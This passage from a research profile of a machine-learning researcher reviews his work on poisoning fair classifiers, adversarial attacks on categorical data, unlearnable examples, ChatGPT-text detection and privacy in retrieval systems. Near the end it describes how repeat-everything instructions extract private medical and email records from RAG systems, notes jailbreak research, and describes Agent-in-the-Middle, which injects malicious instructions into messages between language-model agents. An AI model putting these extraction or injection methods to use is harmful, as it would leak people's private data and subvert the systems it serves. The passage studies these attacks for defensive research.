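A theorem supports the scoring, but only if the poison lies far enough from the clean data. With one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, the poison's centre must be more than about 3.7 standard deviations away. Xu argues that poison closer than this does little damage.

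RFC kept accuracy above 80% and the fairness score at 0.95 or higher under all three attacks in the table. Its main weakness is that it needs clean validation data. An organization that collects data from the public may find that hard to guarantee, although a carefully checked sample might be enough. The comparison is still fair, because Xu used the same clean data to choose the other defenses' settings.

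The results on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, are less convincing. Without a defense, F-Attack lowered the fairness score only from 0.865 to 0.826 at worst with 10% added records, and to 0.802 with 15%. RFC was more accurate under one of the 10% attacks (67.3%) than with no attack (66.1%), so differences of a point or two may be mostly noise.

More fundamentally, the study does not establish Xu's conclusion in the dissertation that fairness methods make linear models more vulnerable to poisoning. The experiments show that fair classifiers are vulnerable. To show that fairness methods increase the vulnerability, he would have to poison an ordinary classifier in the same way and find less damage. The main results include no such classifier, since "no defense" means a fair classifier without a defense. Min-Max, an older attack designed for ordinary classifiers, mostly did less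 damage than F-Attack, but that only shows that F-Attack works better against fair classifiers.

Xu also calls this the first study of its kind, but that can only be true of the narrow claim about fairness methods, because Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, credit two papers from 2020 and 2021 with the first poisoning attacks designed to make models unfair.

### Is there a two-way tension?

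Xu completed the dissertation in 2024. In it, Xu combines these three studies with the 2021 finding on unequal protection of classes, and argues that improving either robustness or fairness can damage the other.

The evidence that adversarial training widens gaps between classes is fairly strong, and some of it comes from outside Xu's group. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) found that training with a larger perturbation bound makes robust accuracy more unequal across classes. The evidence that fairness can reduce robustness comes only from the poisoning study. That study concerns fairness between people rather than image classes, and attacks on training data rather than finished models, so its finding is not really the reverse of the first.

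In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the comparison that Xu's study lacks, but for attacks on trained models. They start from nearly the same example as Xu's 2021 paper, with one narrow and one wide bell curve, and add a fair classifier, which has equal error for both. They prove that, under mild conditions, the natural threshold lies between the fair and robust ones. The table applies their formulas to centres at −2 and 2, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and an attack bound of 0.5.

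| Classifier | Threshold | Standard error, narrow class | Standard error, wide class | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Natural | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Robust | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 14.6% |

The fair classifier equalizes the errors by moving its threshold into the crowded narrow class. More inputs then lie close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the answer.

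Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on face photographs, clothing images and CIFAR-10. Fair models had boundary errors up to 9% larger than natural ones. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), the study's preprint, describes this as a relative increase. The effect is modest, and the main experiments used a fast attack that is weaker than full PGD.

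They also doubt that combining fairness and robustness terms, as Xu's Fair Robust Learning does, eases the trade-off. But they tested their own combined objective rather than Xu's algorithm, which had lowered both the average and the worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10. They propose capping the loss on any single example so that badly misclassified inputs shift the threshold less. This reduced both standard and boundary errors in fair models, so at least part of the conflict seems to come from how people train fair models rather than from fairness itself.

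Chai and Wang argue that the two goals can support each other. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, ICML 2025) develops the argument. It considers an attacker who tries to make a model unfair by raising its scores for an advantaged group and lowering them for a disadvantaged one. Both this attack and an attack on accuracy lower the scores of qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group and raise those of unqualified applicants from the advantaged group, so a model that resists one attack on these applicants resists the other. For everyone else, the attacks move scores in opposite directions, and the proof relies on similar people in the other group. Its guarantee is therefore weak where the groups have little in common.

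In their experiments on celebrity photographs, a small perturbation raised the difference in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. Fairness methods alone did not prevent such increases on any of four datasets. Ordinary adversarial training reduced them, and adding a fairness constraint reduced them further. On the Adult data, training against fairness attacks also made the model's accuracy more robust.

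These results are compatible with Xu's because they answer a different question. Xu measured how unequal a robust model's errors are, and Chai and Wang measured how much an attacker can increase the inequality. A model can have a large gap that an attack barely changes. Mou and colleagues more directly challenge the idea that fairness and robustness conflict, since their FairAT method lowered both average and worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10. Whether the two conflict probably depends on the kind of fairness, the attack and the training method.

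Xu recommends examining any technique for robustness or fairness carefully before using it, especially where both matter. This is good advice even if the tension between the two is avoidable. For future work, he suggests studying how robustness and fairness interact in generative models, language and graphs, and how they relate to privacy, copyright and explainability. He also mentions using small perturbations to protect data, which was already part of his research.

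In Tang's news for 2025, Michigan State University lists the dissertation as runner-up for the International Neural Network Society's doctoral dissertation award.

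## Data protection, language models and the Arizona professorship, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, Xu moved beyond image classifiers. He adapted attacks to text and tables, helped develop perturbations that protect data from unwanted use, and then studied language models.

### Text, tables and small steps

PGD's small steps do not work on words or card types, because a small move along the gradient ends up between two categories. Attackers therefore used search instead. They picked the few features that most influenced the model, then either tried every combination of new values or changed the features greedily, one at a time. With d possible values per feature and ε features to change, trying every combination takes about d^ε runs of the model. Greedy search is much faster but misses many of the best combinations.

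Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, found a way to use gradients after all. Xu was first author, and the paper appeared at ICML in 2023. Their attack, PCAA, gives each feature i a list of probabilities πᵢ, one for each value the feature could take. Probabilities can change by small steps, so the attack looks for the ones that solve

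max over π of { average loss on inputs drawn from π − λ · max(0, Σ CE(xᵢ, πᵢ) − ζ) }

CE is minus the logarithm of the probability that feature i keeps its original value. The penalty starts when the sum passes ζ, which discourages changes to many features at once. A random draw has no gradient, so the researchers replace it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. After gradient ascent, they draw 100 inputs from the resulting distribution and keep any that the model misclassifies and that stay within the limit on changed features.

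The table gives the success rate and average running time for three kinds of data.

| Data | Features changed, at most | Exhaustive search | Greedy search | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion records | 2 | 81.2%, 2,028 s | 71.3%, 38 s | 80.5%, 14 s |
| Intrusion records | 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2%, 43 s | 96.6%, 15 s |
| News text | 4 | 83.1%, 19,160 s | 74.5%, 16 s | 84.7%, 18 s |
| Gene fragments | 3 | 86.6%, 1.4 s | 78.2%, 0.9 s | 86.1%, 3.2 s |

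PCAA is most useful when features have many possible values. Each of the 20 features in the intrusion records has 1,103, while those in the gene fragments have five, and there exhaustive search was as good and faster. (PCAA can beat exhaustive search because the latter only tries combinations of the features it picked at the start.)

PCAA is also fast enough to use in adversarial training. On news text, the resulting models were about 10 points more robust than models trained against HotFlip, an older attack that swaps characters. On film reviews, they were slightly less robust than models trained with ASCC, a defense that relies on similar words lying close together in a model's internal representation. Xu's method doesn't rely on this, so it should suit other kinds of categorical data, but Xu and colleagues tested the defense only on text. They excluded the intrusion and gene data, saying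 that each had no more than 1,000 records, but elsewhere in the paper they report 242,467 records for the intrusion dataset.

Financial records usually contain both numbers and categories. Xu studied such records with five researchers from Visa Research, where he had been an intern. *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-Attack, which simultaneously adjusts the numbers with PGD and the categories with PCAA's probabilities.

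M-Attack also tries to keep the altered record plausible. If an attacker changed an 18-year-old loan applicant's family status from "child" to "parent", a reviewer might well notice. The attack therefore penalizes the distance

D(x′, x) = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)

where x is the original record, x′ is the altered one, and Σ describes how features vary together in genuine records. Changes that break the usual patterns add more to the distance than changes that follow them.

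An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier and also got past a detector strict enough to reject the most unusual tenth of genuine records. On card transactions and online advertising data, M-Attack succeeded more often than methods that changed the numbers first and the categories afterwards. On loan applications, every method did well. But the attacker knew all the model's parameters and had plenty of genuine records, which few fraudsters would. The only model attacked was a small neural network, and the researchers left tree-based models, which are common for this kind of data, to future work.

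### Perturbations that protect data

The owner of a dataset can also use small perturbations, in effect poisoning their own data. An unlearnable example is a training example altered so that people hardly notice the change but a model learns nothing useful from it. Someone could alter photographs this way before posting them, in case a company trains a model on them without permission.

Error-minimizing noise (EMN), the best-known method for making unlearnable examples, reverses adversarial training by looking for perturbations that make the loss as small as possible:

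min over f of min over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The perturbations contain simple patterns that indicate each image's class. A network trained on these images learns the patterns, because that is easier than learning what a horse looks like, and then fails on ordinary images.

In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022), Jie Ren, Xu and colleagues showed that this protection depends heavily on how the trainer uses the data. Ren and Xu shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared in 2023 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. On CIFAR-10, EMN cut the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 93.8% to 14.7%. But a trainer can start with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The network learns to match two altered copies of the same image, and the trainer then fits a simple classifier to what it has learned. This gave 89.8% accuracy with the protected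 images, against 90.0% with unprotected ones.

They wanted protection that transfers from one type of training to another and from one dataset to another. EMN did poorly on both kinds of transfer. When they swapped its perturbations among images of the same class, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 30.7%, so each perturbation worked best on the image EMN had made it for.

Their method, TUE, chooses perturbations that minimize

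contrastive loss + λ · average over pairs of classes of (σᵢ + σⱼ)/dᵢⱼ

Here σᵢ is the average distance of class i's perturbations from their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. Minimizing the contrastive loss creates a shortcut for training without labels. Minimizing the ratio packs each class's perturbations into a tight cluster far from the others, which creates a shortcut for training with labels. The ratio doesn't depend on the images, so this shortcut should also work on other images.

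The table shows accuracy on clean test images. SN is noise drawn from a hand-designed distribution, UCL is a method made for contrastive learning, and SimCLR is a common form of contrastive learning.

| Protection | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-100, labels | CIFAR-100, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 90.0% | 74.5% | 63.7% |
| EMN | 14.7% | 89.8% | 5.2% | 62.0% |
| SN | 19.2% | 88.9% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
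| UCL | 92.9% | 47.8% | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 52.4% | 0.8% | 19.5% |

TUE was the only method that worked in both settings. It reduced accuracy to chance level when the network trained with labels, but gave only partial protection without them, with CIFAR-10 accuracy ranging from 35.6% to 63.4% across three contrastive methods. The main tests used the same contrastive method to make the perturbations and to train on the perturbed data, so they don't show how TUE performs against a method its user did not anticipate.

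TUE's perturbations transferred very well between datasets. Those made on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on house numbers to between 9.8% and 11.3%, compared with 27.6% for EMN. SN did equally well at 9.6%, so TUE's advance is to combine such transfer with some protection against contrastive learning. The experiments altered every training image, whereas someone who posts a few photographs controls very little of a company's dataset.

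Later work suggests that this kind of protection does not last. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) describes how adversarial training partly overcame the protection, new perturbations withstood that training, and stronger training methods followed. The paper's own countermeasure passes the images through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and makes them usable again for training with or without labels. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) cleans the images with a network that compresses and rebuilds them, and compares this with simpler measures such as heavy JPEG compression.

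TUE's perturbations are as small as those in Xu's other image work (8/255), so purification would probably remove much of their effect too. An owner also can't update photographs that someone has already copied, and whoever copied them can wait for a better countermeasure. Researchers are still trying to protect data against several types of training at once, as in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026).

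Xu also worked on two image watermarks in projects led by Yingqian Cui, as third author on DiffusionShield and fourth on FT-Shield. A watermark can help owners show that someone trained a model on their images, but it does not prevent the training. According to slides from the MSU Trustworthy AI Group, DiffusionShield covers the initial training of an image generator, and FT-Shield covers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing generator on new images.

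### Detecting ChatGPT's writing

Models can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Xu was first author, with Ren and colleagues, of *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), which reported this in classifiers trained to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's.

They built a dataset, HC-Var, with 45,000 texts by ChatGPT and about 99,000 by people, covering news, reviews, essays and answers to questions. They used three prompts for each task and usually specified a length. When the training and test texts came from the same mixture, a detector based on the language model RoBERTa had an F1 score of 0.98 or higher on every task. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses ChatGPT texts or flags human ones.) GPTZero, a commercial detector, scored between 0.89 and 0.94.

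The trained detectors did worse on unfamiliar prompts. One trained on plain answers to questions scored 0.64 on answers that ChatGPT had written as if for a five-year-old. It almost never mistook human texts for ChatGPT's, so it must have missed about half of ChatGPT's answers. A detector trained on the child-friendly answers scored 0.89 on the plain ones.

Xu's explanation is that the child-friendly answers are closer to human writing. If the ChatGPT texts used to train a detector differ from human texts in many ways, the detector can rely on differences unrelated to who wrote them, such as length. When no length was specified, ChatGPT wrote much longer reviews than people did, and a detector trained on those reviews tended to label short ChatGPT reviews as human. Xu therefore advises collecting ChatGPT texts that resemble human ones, especially in length.

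Detectors also lost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but a few new examples often helped. The table gives F1 scores before and after further training on ten human and ten ChatGPT texts from the new task. The last column is for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on only those 20 texts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | 20 texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Essays | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| News | Answers | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
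| Reviews | Answers | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Essays | Answers | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Essays | Reviews | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Earlier training on another task clearly helped the detector with answers, which supports Xu's view that some signs of ChatGPT's writing are common to several tasks. With essays, however, a detector trained on the 20 texts alone did just as well as one first trained on news.

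The study covers only ChatGPT as it was in 2023. Xu and colleagues note that they did not test other language models, texts that another model rephrased, or texts that a person and ChatGPT wrote together. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to detecting text from newer models, but the advice about collecting data should still apply.

### Privacy in retrieval systems

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents related to a user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. A company might connect a chatbot to its emails or patient records this way. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether users could extract those documents. Xu was the sixth of 11 authors.

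Their attacker can only submit questions. Each question includes text on a chosen subject, so that the system retrieves matching documents, and an instruction to repeat everything the model has received. They tested the attack on 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients and on 500,000 emails from the former energy company Enron. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the language model, 250 questions about particular diseases extracted 148 relevant medical passages, and 250 questions aimed at contact details extracted 205 pieces of personal information from the emails.

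Random questions worked too. Between 22% and 46% of them produced word-for-word passages, depending on the model and dataset.

Simple defenses gave mixed results. Reordering the retrieved documents by relevance hardly helped. Summarizing them first cut leakage from random questions by about half, but targeted questions then extracted slightly more personal information from the emails, probably because a summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question. Retrieving only very close matches reduced leakage but could make the system less useful.

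The "good" in the title is that retrieval made a model less likely to output its own training data. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. They used 5,000 prompts to extract email addresses, and gave the model the beginnings of 1,000 training passages to see how many it would complete.

| Added to the prompt | Email addresses from training data | Training passages completed |
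|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 245 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 211 |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 252 | 203 |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 34 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved emails from another source | 4 | 33 |

This is probably because the model draws on the retrieved text instead of its memory. It only helps if the retrieved text contains no private information. When the system retrieved other emails, the model revealed 65 phone numbers from them, compared with 27 from its training data without retrieval. The result also comes from one small model and one part of its training data.

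Xu co-wrote a follow-up, *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024), which proposes replacing private documents with synthetic ones. It also cites work by another group that extracted data from RAG systems already in commercial use. By 2026 there was enough research on the subject for Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues to publish *SoK*, a systematic review of the risks and proposed defenses.

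Xu was also third author on *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content. Lin, He and colleagues argue that successful jailbreaks make the model's internal representation of a harmful request more like that of a harmless one.

### Arizona and recent work

As a doctoral candidate, Xu gave a talk on machine-learning safety at Florida State University. In the abstract, he divides the work into finding adversarial examples, which expose a model's weaknesses, and building models that resist them. He presents his attacks on discrete data as progress on the first task. He also writes that adversarial training, a popular defense, has a "frequently ignored" limitation because it protects unevenly.

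Xu joined the University of Arizona in 2024, and his post is now in the School of Electrical, Computing, and Software Engineering. His faculty profile gives robustness, fairness and privacy as research interests, and machine learning and artificial intelligence as teaching interests. It lists no courses, grants or students.

Xu has continued to work with his former Michigan State colleagues. Pengfei He led two papers in February 2025, with Xu as third author on one and fourth on the other.

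He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that researchers should rethink what data poisoning is for. They write that attacks on large language models are difficult in practice because developers control and clean their data and train in several stages, so poison may never get in or may lose its effect. They still want researchers to develop realistic attacks to find out how serious the danger is, but they also suggest using poisoning to uncover and reduce biases, harmful outputs and false statements, and to learn how particular training data affects a model's behaviour. This is a position paper and does not test these uses. Unlearnable examples are an earlier constructive use of poisoning, in which it protects data.

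The other paper, *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), deals with teams of language-model agents that cooperate by sending each other messages. It introduced Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack that intercepts and alters those messages without needing to take over any of the agents. A separate language model writes malicious instructions that fit the conversation and revises its approach as it goes.

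The attack worked on several agent frameworks, communication structures and real applications. It requires access to the messages, so the danger to a system depends on how well its operator secures them. The result suggests that testing each agent separately is not enough, because an attacker can compromise the whole system through the messages alone.
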